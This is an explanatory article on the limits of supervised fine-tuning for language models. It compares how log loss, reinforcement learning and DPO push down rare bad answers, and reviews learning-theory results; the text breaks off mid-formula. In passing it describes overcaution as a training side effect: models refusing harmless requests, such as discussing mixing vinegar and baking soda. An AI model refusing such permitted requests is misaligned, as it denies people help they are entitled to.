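# The Limits of Supervised Fine-Tuning: Rare Failures and Preference Trade-offs

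## Supervised fine-tuning and the claim about its limits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training language models such as those behind chatbots. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text, collect prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to reproduce those answers. Other stages usually follow, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers or from scores on answers it has written itself. Courses and textbooks often explain the need for these stages by saying that SFT, because it uses only good answers, gives a model no information about bad ones, leaves rare failures in place, and cannot determine how much thoroughness to give up for brevity. How much of this is true affects where in training developers should try to remove a bad behaviour.

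### Probabilities, pretraining and demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To produce an answer, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out:

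$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer.

Suppose someone asks whether they can mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom. A short, acceptable answer is "No, the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas." A longer acceptable answer explains that acids release chlorine from bleach, describes what the gas does to the lungs, and advises rinsing the surface before switching products. A bad answer is "Yes, together they make a stronger cleaner." The model gives each of these answers some probability. If all the possible wordings of the bad answer have a combined probability of one in a thousand, about one in a thousand people who ask will get it.

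Pretraining sets these probabilities first. It adjusts the model to predict an enormous body of websites, books and code. Ideally, the model learns to continue any passage the way such text tends to continue. On a web page, another question, an advertisement or confident bad advice from a forum might follow the question about bleach, and a model that predicts web pages well has to allow for all of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective "misaligned" with the aim of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers cannot simply write the user's aim into the training objective instead. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that for many tasks, such as giving a funny reply, nobody knows how to express that aim as a quantity to optimise.

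SFT gets around the difficulty by imitation. Its raw material is the demonstration, a prompt paired with an answer for the model to reproduce. People write some demonstrations and stronger models write many more. The training method is the same next-token prediction as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. That loss is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the demonstrated text:

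$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives the short answer about bleach a probability of 0.02. The loss is then 3.9, and if training raises the probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.9. The demonstration includes neither the bad answer nor the thorough one, so we can't tell from it whether the person who wrote the short answer would have liked the thorough one more or less.

### The stages after SFT

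Preference optimisation uses a different kind of record, which contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers can use this format to mark the short answer as better than the bad answer about bleach, or as better than the thorough answer if they want brevity.

There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older way begins with a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r$. Its training rests on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores:

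$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Once the scores fit the human choices, reinforcement learning (RL) begins. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the model from producing odd text that happens to score well. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probability distribution is from the SFT model's.

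The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does not use a reward model. It directly raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

RL also does not need human judgment when a program can check the result. A test suite can run a model's code, and a script can compare its answer to a math problem with the correct one. No such program exists for the tone of a condolence letter, which is one reason preference data is still used.

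The three-step sequence of SFT, reward model and RL became standard through InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors worked as labellers, supplying the demonstrations and comparisons. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the reward-model data about 33,000. For each reward-model prompt, labellers ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The RL step used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. In the main test, labellers compared InstructGPT with the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus three points. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters.

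InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter model that had received only SFT. In a sense this margin proves, as people often say, that SFT falls short. It does not isolate the value of showing a model what is bad, because the winning model also had human judgments on 33,000 further prompts, trained on its own answers, and followed a different objective. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the choice of demonstrations mattered greatly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. The resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, against the model trained on 13,000 prompts like those of real customers.

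Since then the recipe has grown and the order of its stages has changed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, alternated between SFT and RL. The first round of SFT used more than 100,000 worked solutions and was followed by large-scale RL. The second used about 800,000 examples, most of them filtered outputs of the RL-trained model, and was followed by more RL. In 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi, NVIDIA and DeepSeek, switched to training a set of specialist models from a shared SFT model and merging their skills into one final model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and the specialists correct them.

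*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes SFT in late 2026 as overlapping heavily with the last part of pretraining and serving largely to prepare a model for RL, with long worked-out reasoning as its demonstrations. RL has also grown relative to pretraining. It took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for R1, but more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection's Beam, from October 2026. Lambert cautions that RL spends much of this time generating text, so its share of actual computation is smaller. This doesn't show that SFT can't do what RL does, since developers may prefer RL because of cost or because they want abilities that no demonstrator has. But "SFT first, feedback afterwards" is a simplification, since R1 went through SFT in the middle of its RL.

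### What the claim asserts

The claim about SFT has three parts, and they need separate evidence.

1. SFT carries no negative signal, that is, no training information that marks an output as bad or as worse than another.
2. It therefore leaves rare failures untouched: bad outputs that occur on unusual prompts or in a small share of samples.
3. It cannot settle trade-offs, where more of one good quality in an answer means less of another.

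Zhou argues in a popular O'Reilly article on post-training that SFT "only teaches the model what to do", so the model may still produce problematic outputs on prompts that the training data represents poorly. Chaudhari and colleagues argue more technically that SFT provides no supervision for neutral or undesirable outputs, while RL learns from both good and bad samples. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, teaches much the same.

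BlueDot's explainer also says that SFT can penalise a model for correct answers that differ from the demonstrated one. If so, SFT must penalise incorrect answers too, since they also differ from the demonstration. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the total probability of all other answers. The complaint that SFT gives "no signal about bad outputs" can then only mean that SFT does not single them out, which is a weaker claim.

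The claim that rare failures follow from the missing negative signal is also weaker than the word "therefore" implies. Zhou's worry is about prompts that the data covers thinly, which are a problem for every method. Chaudhari and colleagues spend much of their own analysis on reward models that give wrong scores on prompts unlike those in their training data. But RL does let developers train a model on a wide range of hostile prompts by scoring its responses, without writing an ideal answer to each prompt, as Zhou argues for safety training.

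Raschka gives the clearest example of a trade-off. Two answers explain gradient descent (a standard method for training models) correctly, one in two sentences and the other in a page. A demonstration can show the short answer, and a preference pair adds that it is better than that particular long one. But Raschka allows that demonstrations can teach style well if they are consistent, and he would add preference training only to fix a measured failure. So the disagreement is mostly about demonstrations that are inconsistent or too few to show when an answer is too short.

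### Three things that are easy to run together

People who say that SFT falls short may be objecting to any of three features: it trains only on good answers, it uses log loss, and the answers usually come from a source other than the model being trained. Some common methods have only some of these features.

| Method | Trains on answers marked as bad or worse | Uses log loss on the answer | Trains on the model's own answers |
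|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | No | Yes | No |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on pairs from other models | Yes | No | No |
| RL with a score for each answer | Usually | No | Yes |

Filtered SFT is called rejection sampling. In Zhou's illustration, a model writes the same small program 64 times, 40 versions pass the tests, and the ten cleanest become demonstrations. The model then trains with log loss on only these good answers, but they are on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model itself. If this works much better than SFT on other people's answers, the problem with ordinary SFT is more the source of the answers than the lack of bad examples.

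The last row includes "usually" because RL provides a negative signal only if its designers set up the rewards to do so. The simplest RL update weights each sampled answer by its reward. If right answers get a reward of one and wrong answers get zero, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and the model again learns only from its successes. Most current algorithms avoid this by subtracting a baseline from the reward. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so a wrong answer in a group that also contains right ones scores below average and becomes less likely.

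### Why good answers might be enough

The main reason to doubt the claim is that a model trained on enough good answers may stop giving bad ones. If SFT brings the acceptable answers about bleach to a combined probability of 99.99%, the dangerous one can have at most 0.01%, even though no training example mentioned it. The same would hold for questions about bleach and ammonia if the model has learned that mixing cleaners can be dangerous.

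The strength of that claim depends on what "enough" means. A failure rate of 0.01% is unlikely to show up in a test of a few hundred prompts, but still means a hundred dangerous answers for every million people who ask. There is evidence, though, that SFT can be quite effective in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved very similarly to the production versions across a set of safety-relevant evaluations.

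A smaller case comes from code completion, where a model fills a gap in the middle of a program and sometimes invents functions that do not exist. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), SFT on the good completions alone came within about one percentage point of ORPO, a method that also trains on the rejected ones, on exact matches with the correct code. DPO collapsed when trained on the same pairs of good and rejected completions. These results partly reflect the task, which rewards a model for stopping at the right place, something DPO handled badly. But the researchers had also selected their training examples by how hard the wrong completions were to tell from the right ones, so the wrong completions influenced which examples went into the SFT data even though they were not included in it.

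## What the training loss registers about bad answers

Raising the probability of a demonstrated answer lowers the combined probability of all other answers, but it isn't obvious how much one particular bad answer loses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) wrote in *ORPO*, the paper that introduced the training method of that name, that log loss gives "no direct penalty or compensation" to tokens other than the demonstrated one. They pointed out that the loss sums over the whole vocabulary but multiplies the term for every token except the demonstrated one by zero. That is correct, but the remaining term is the log-probability of the demonstrated token, which also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

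### The gradient of log loss

Let $z_i$ be the logit of option $i$, $p_i$ its probability, and $y$ the demonstrated option. The loss and its slope with respect to each logit are

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is one for the demonstrated option and zero for the rest. Training moves each logit against its slope. The demonstrated logit goes up by $1 - p_y$ times the step size, and every other logit goes down by its own probability times the step size. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, proved a version of this that also covers variants of SFT in which some tokens count more than others. As long as no token has a negative weight, the demonstrated logit rises and its competitors fall, or nothing moves.

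The penalty on a bad output therefore depends only on how probable the output already is.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good answer A with probability 0.5, another good answer B with 0.3, and a bad answer with 0.2. The demonstration shows A. One step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.3 and lowers the bad answer's by 0.2, and the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The bad answer is less likely than before, but it has gone from 67% as likely as B to 74%. A second step on the same demonstration gives 0.78, 0.13 and 0.10, which brings it to 77%. If the bad answer had started out more likely than B, it would have become less likely relative to B instead, because the update lowers each answer that wasn't shown according to its probability, regardless of its quality.

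SFT suppresses good alternatives in real models. In an example from *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a worked solution reaches "Now,", and the model gives "divide", "let" and "we" a third each. All three could begin a sensible next step. The demonstration continues with "divide", so SFT pushes the other two down as hard as it would push down a mistake of the same probability. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, then examined non-target tokens to which the original model had given a probability of at least 5%. After ordinary SFT, between 3.7% and 13.3% of them had fallen below 0.1%. Some of these drops may have been improvements, since a token can be likely under the original model without being good. But when the researchers added a loss term that kept the alternatives in their original proportions to one another, average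 scores on math, code and general knowledge rose for all three models, although ordinary SFT still scored higher on math for Llama-3.1-8B.

SFT separates good answers from bad ones better with many demonstrations of a prompt than with one. If option $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the demonstrations for a prompt, its average slope is $p_i - q_i$. When 30% of the demonstrations show B, B's probability stops falling once it reaches 0.3, while the probability of an answer that never appears keeps falling as long as it is above zero. A large enough dataset therefore does let SFT separate good answers from bad ones, provided the good ones appear in it. Rare failures are difficult because the slope pushing their probability down is so small.

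### What a rare failure costs

Take a model that gives good answers in exactly the right proportions, except that it puts a total probability of $\varepsilon$ on failures. Every good answer then has $1-\varepsilon$ times its ideal probability, and each demonstration costs the model an extra

$$-\log(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$$

in nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithm is the natural one. A model that fails a tenth of the time pays about 0.105 nats per demonstration. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the extra cost is 0.0001 nats, so it takes some 10,000 demonstrations to add up to one nat, and they all have to be on prompts where the failure could occur.

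One nat is weak evidence, because it means a flawless model would make the whole set of demonstrations only 2.7 times as probable as the flawed model does. A ratio of twenty to one requires three nats, or 30,000 relevant demonstrations, which is more than twice the number of prompts in InstructGPT's SFT dataset.

Log loss penalizes a model far more for omitting good answers than for adding bad ones. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) points out that a model that gives zero probability to even one reference answer has an infinite loss. Even a huge share of bad outputs adds little by comparison. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes an image model that produces noise 99% of the time and draws from an excellent model the other 1%. Its loss per image exceeds the excellent model's by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, whereas the losses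 of different image models can differ by thousands. The same bound holds for text. If a good model's loss on a 500-token answer is one nat per token, a model that wrote gibberish 99 times out of 100 could have a loss less than 1% higher. Developers therefore can't determine a failure rate from a loss curve, and a change of 0.0001 nats would be invisible on one.

### Three pushes on the same failure

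To see how much better methods with a negative signal do, it is simplest to treat each complete answer as a single option with its own logit. If the failure has probability $p$, an SFT step on some other answer lowers the failure's logit by $p$, as above.

RL tries to raise the expected reward, which is each answer's reward times its probability, summed over all answers. The slope of that sum with respect to the failure's logit gives a downward push of

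$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average reward of the other answers and the reward of the failure. With a gap of one and a rare failure, this is almost exactly the push from SFT. The factor $p$ is there because RL acts on what the model writes. A failure that does get sampled receives a strong push, but at $p = 0.0001$ that happens about once in 10,000 answers. The other answers do not share equally in the probability that the failure loses. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a step that lowers an error's probability raises each alternative's logit in proportion to the alternative's own probability, so the current favourites gain most.

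DPO behaves differently. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method and worked out its gradient. Each pair raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w), \qquad \hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the starting model, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the $\hat r$ terms for the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to the copy. At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so both $\hat r$ terms are zero and the weight is $\beta/2$. With one logit per answer, the terms for all other answers cancel, so the preferred logit rises and the rejected logit falls by $\beta/2$ each, regardless of $p$.

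| Training step | Push on the failure's logit | If $p = 0.2$ | If $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another answer | $p$ | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| RL, average over samples, reward gap of 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| DPO, pair that names the failure, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta/2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO, average over pairs sampled from the model, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta p(1-p)$ | 0.016 | 0.00001 |

With Rafailov and colleagues' default $\beta$ of 0.1, a DPO pair that has a failure as its rejected answer initially pushes against that failure 500 times as hard as SFT does if the failure occurs once in 10,000 answers. SFT pushes harder against failures that occur in more than 5% of answers. These figures are per unit of learning rate, and developers may well use a lower rate for DPO than for SFT. If the rate were ten times lower, DPO's push against the rare failure would be 50 times as strong as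 SFT's.

The last row of the table matters most for the claim about SFT. In the usual DPO recipe, which Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model writes both answers and people then choose between them. A rare failure appears in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of such pairs, so the average push again includes the factor $p$ and is only a tenth of SFT's. Both DPO rows use the same loss function, so the 500-fold advantage comes from someone having found the failure and put it in the training data. This is possible only with a method that accepts bad examples, which SFT does not.

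### SFT as reinforcement learning without bad examples

SFT and RL are closer relatives than their names suggest. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, start from a simple form of RL on stored answers, in which a distribution $\mu$ supplies answers and each has a reward of $+1$ if right and $-1$ if wrong. On average, training then increases

$$\sum_{\text{right}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y)$$

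If every reward is $+1$ and the data are fixed in advance, the second sum disappears and the first is the SFT log loss with its sign reversed. SFT is thus the special case of reward-weighted training in which every example is a success.

Two other papers describe SFT similarly. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as RL with a constant reward of one and a baseline of zero, and proposes using the model's current chance of success as the baseline. This change gives less weight to demonstrations the model has already mastered, but it does not add bad answers to the training. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine that the model samples each token itself. RL then reproduces the log-loss gradient only if the demonstrated token earns a reward of one divided by its probability and every other token earns zero.

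Giving mistakes zero reward matters less here than it might seem. When the model generates its own training answers, subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, as Le Roux and colleagues note. A baseline changes how much a single sampled mistake contributes, but the average push on a failure is $p(1-p)\Delta$ either way.

Dropping the bad examples makes training more stable. The first sum above can never exceed zero, since no probability exceeds one. The second has no such limit, because the objective keeps improving as the probability of any wrong answer approaches zero. Training directly against a wrong answer with probability $p$ pushes its logit down by $1-p$, so the push is strongest when the answer is already very unlikely. SFT pushes the logit down by $p$, so its push weakens as the answer becomes less likely.

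Such training also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that its objective has no target and that a single step moves probability towards whatever is currently most probable under the model. In the three-answer example, a first step of size 1 against the bad answer works well, giving A a probability of 0.62, B 0.31 and the bad answer 0.07, a better result than SFT's. But if the most probable answer had been a second bad answer, it would have gained the most. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones without DPO's fading weight, and on a summarisation task the model produced long strings of the word "when".

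Le Roux and colleagues tested what SFT gives up for its stability. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, then trained it on the results. With the simple rule above, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs no longer stated an answer in the required form. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable, but its final accuracy was well below that of TOPR, the researchers' own method, which used all the solutions. TOPR weights the penalty on a wrong answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when sampled, capped at one, so the penalty shrinks as the model stops giving that answer. They proved that setting any fixed minimum above zero for this weight makes the objective unbounded again.

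The best results came when correct solutions had only 10–20% of the total weight. In a version with several rounds of training, the researchers kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% under ordinary sampling. Wrong answers contain useful information that SFT discards. But about a third of the sampled solutions in the main dataset were wrong, so the experiment concerns common errors. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would hardly have appeared in the data.

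### Where the one-option picture breaks

A bad answer can share most of its tokens with a good one. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has to say which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9, where the right and wrong answers are identical up to the last token. They use this example to argue that SFT has only "one-sided optimization power" and may leave the wrong ending likely.

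The wrong answer can even become more likely. Suppose the model begins its reply with the shared sentence 10% of the time and then gives the wrong ending 40% of the time, so the wrong answer has a probability of 4%. Demonstrations of the right answer might raise the shared part to 80% and cut the wrong ending to 15%. The wrong answer's probability would then triple to 12%, even though every demonstration made its last token less likely. This is one way to explain why Hong and colleagues saw the probability of rejected responses rise during SFT on the preferred ones.

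Shared parameters complicate matters further. A model does not store a separate logit for every prompt and token. It computes them all from the same parameters, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the first-order effect of one training step on prompt $x$ on the first token of the answer to another prompt $x'$:

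$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of slopes derived above, which are the probability minus one for the demonstrated token and the probability itself for every other token. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls $\mathcal{G}$, $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ prediction gap, similarity and normalisation.

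The similarity factor can help or hurt. Demonstrations that warn against mixing bleach and vinegar may also make the model less likely to approve of mixing bleach and ammonia. If so, far more demonstrations are relevant to that failure than just those with matching prompts. But the same demonstrations may also make the model refuse to discuss mixing vinegar and baking soda, a harmless combination.

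DPO's strong push has side effects of the same kind. If each answer had its own logit, a DPO pair would always make the preferred answer more likely, because it would raise that answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's and leave the rest unchanged. The results were different in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on pairs of chatbot answers. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.4, as intended, but that of preferred answers also fell by 11.9, which made them roughly 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers fell by 27.6, while the outputs that were already most likely gained 5.9. Mouiche and Bahi then weakened the push on rejected answers whose tokens had already become improbable. Preferred answers now gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4, though the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by 8.5 instead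 of 14.5. Naming a failure lets training act on it strongly, but the initial figure of 500 to one doesn't include the effect on other answers.

The training loss also does not cover text that no demonstration contains. During SFT the model predicts each token of a demonstrated answer from the demonstrated tokens before it, but in use it continues from its own words. If it opens its reply about bleach and vinegar with "Yes, together", and no demonstration begins that way, the loss has no term for what should come next. The demonstrations push against the opening "Yes" in proportion to its probability, but they do not show the model how to correct itself after writing it. The loss also has no term for answers to prompts unlike any in the data. The estimate of 10,000 demonstrations does not apply to these prompts, because none of the demonstrations is directly relevant, and whether the failure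 becomes rarer depends entirely on what the model carries over from other text.

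## Theorems on learning from correct examples alone

Demonstrations on one set of prompts make failures rarer on other prompts only if the model generalises from them correctly. Learning theorists have long studied how far correct examples alone can ensure this. Some theorems show that a learner needs bad examples, but they assume a stricter goal than a chatbot has to meet. Others trace the difficulty to log loss, or to a set of models too limited to match the demonstrator, and show that a different learner could succeed with the same demonstrations.

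### Telling a language from a larger one

Mark Gold posed the basic problem in 1967. He defined a language as any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the acceptable answers to a question. An adversary picks one language from a known list and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. It never sees an invalid string and is never told whether a guess was right. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, which Gold called identifying the language in the limit.

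Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings with even length. After a thousand even-length strings, both are still possible, because the next string might have odd length. A learner that guesses "even" until an odd-length string appears, and "all strings" from then on, will eventually be right, but no number of examples fixed in advance is always enough to tell which candidate is correct.

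With infinitely many candidates, even eventual success can be impossible. Suppose the strings are integers, and the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for every integer $n$, "all integers from $n$ upwards". The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the adversary keeps counting upwards, and the learner never identifies that language. If the learner always makes the next guess, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

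Labelled invalid examples remove the problem. The learner guesses "all integers" until it sees an integer marked invalid, and from then on guesses that the language starts at the smallest valid integer it has seen. It makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

Similarly, if a model is fine-tuned only on safe answers about cleaning products, a larger language that contains these answers and some dangerous ones fits the demonstrations just as well, and no further safe answer can rule it out.

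### Producing valid strings is easier

A chatbot, though, only has to give one acceptable answer, not state which answers are acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's game so that after each example the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the true language. It still gets no feedback. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate on the list, but not whether it belongs to the true language.

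This is trivial in the examples above. A learner that outputs even-length strings is right under both candidates, and a learner that always outputs the next integer above the largest one so far is right from the first step, whichever set of integers the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is possible for every countable collection, meaning one that can be arranged in a finite or infinite list. If the list is finite, a number of examples known in advance is also enough for the learner to keep producing valid strings forever.

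So correct examples alone can sometimes teach a learner to avoid bad outputs. The algorithm in the proof keeps a set of provisional languages that fit the examples and moves to smaller and smaller ones as more examples come in. As a result, it may output invalid strings early on and later produce strings from only a narrow part of the true language. The integer learner's output is also narrow, since it never outputs a number below those it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the two phases to hallucination and to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a learner could avoid both.

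### Valid and fully varied at once

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most collections it cannot, at least for a broad class of generators that includes models trained to predict the next token. In their setting chance replaces the adversary. The training set $S_n$ consists of $n$ strings drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the true language $K$ and to nothing else. Write $\operatorname{supp}(G_n)$ for the set of strings that the trained generator $G_n$ can output with any positive probability. The generator is consistent if

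$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n\big] \to 1$$

as $n$ grows, so that everything it can output is valid and new. It has breadth if

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n\big] \to 1$$

so that it can output every valid string that was not in the training set.

The integers show why the two goals conflict. Suppose the examples so far go down to −5. A generator that can output −6 is wrong if the language starts at −5, and one that can't lacks breadth if the language is all the integers. More generally, if a generator met both conditions, a learner could identify $K$ by checking which strings the generator can produce. But an argument like Gold's shows that identifying $K$ is impossible for most infinite collections.

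Kalavasis and colleagues proved that both goals can be achieved together for every countable collection when labelled invalid strings are also available. They suggested that feedback after pretraining, which contains such negative examples, may therefore be crucial for reducing hallucination without losing variety.

This is the best theoretical support for the claim that SFT needs a negative signal, but it depends heavily on the two definitions. A chatbot doesn't need breadth in this sense, because nobody is worse off if it answers every question about bleach correctly but could never produce some of the millions of acceptable wordings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result applies once developers give up those wordings.

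Consistency is also a strange standard for a language model. Models usually compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so they can in principle output any string. A model therefore counts as inconsistent whether it was trained with SFT, DPO or RL, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. A model that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten and one that does so one time in a trillion are both inconsistent. The theorem doesn't address the practical question about rare failures, which is how small their probability becomes.

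The theorem also assumes many negative examples, enough to eventually rule out every false candidate. A fixed set of preference pairs may not do this. In the integer example, labeling −1,000 as invalid shows that the language has a lower bound but not whether −6 is valid.

### One correct answer per question

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a goal much closer to that of SFT. The learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, and must then answer new questions correctly. It doesn't have to reproduce the demonstrator's mix of answers. It is given a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. Each function specifies which answers are correct for each question. Joshi, Li and colleagues asked whether maximum likelihood would work. This method picks the model that makes the demonstrations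 most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss.

Maximum likelihood can fail even with only two possible reward functions and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one function only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both answers are always correct. Suppose the first function is the true one. Every demonstration then shows 0, and a model trained by maximum likelihood learns to give that answer to the questions in the data. The log loss does not depend on the model's answers to any other questions, so a model that answers 1 to all of them can still have the lowest possible loss. If the training questions are a tiny share of those people ask, that model will be wrong almost every time.

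The theorem is about *some* model with the lowest loss, which limits what it implies about practice. Another model with the same loss answers 0 everywhere, and a neural network trained only on answers of 0 would very probably keep answering 0. The example shows that log loss doesn't distinguish between the two models, so which one training produces depends on whatever else shapes the model, such as its architecture and pretraining.

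Joshi and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can fail without ties when it can choose only between models that spread their probability evenly over all the answers that are correct under one candidate. In one example, there is a single question with 200 possible answers. Candidate A makes 100 of them correct, candidate B makes 101 correct, and the two sets share one answer. If B is the true function and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the model based on A gives that answer a probability of 1/100, while the model based on B gives it 1/101. A therefore has the lower log loss, however many demonstrations there are, and 99% of the resulting answers are wrong. A more flexible model would learn the shared answer, so the failure comes from combining log loss with a set of models that doesn't include the demonstrator.

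The same demonstrations are enough for a different learner. It gives each candidate reward function a weight of one and answers each question with the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting the functions under which that answer is correct. Then it sees the demonstration and updates the weights:

- If the demonstrated answer is wrong under a function, its weight drops to zero.
- If the demonstrated answer is correct under a function but the learner's own answer is not, its weight doubles.
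- Otherwise the weight stays the same.

The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the doubling never adds more weight than the eliminations remove. The total never exceeds its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true function, which is never eliminated. After $M$ mistakes,

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

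With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, although it is never told when it makes one. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the surviving candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$. In the example with answers 0 and 1, the weighted learner always answers 0, because 0 is correct under both functions.

This is strong evidence against the view that correct answers contain too little information. The obstacle in these examples is likelihood maximisation. However, the learner does get information about bad answers from the list of candidate functions. Knowing that list is a substantial assumption, and ordinary SFT has no equivalent except what the model learned in pretraining.

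The number of demonstrations also remains large when failures are rare. To bring the failure rate down to $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

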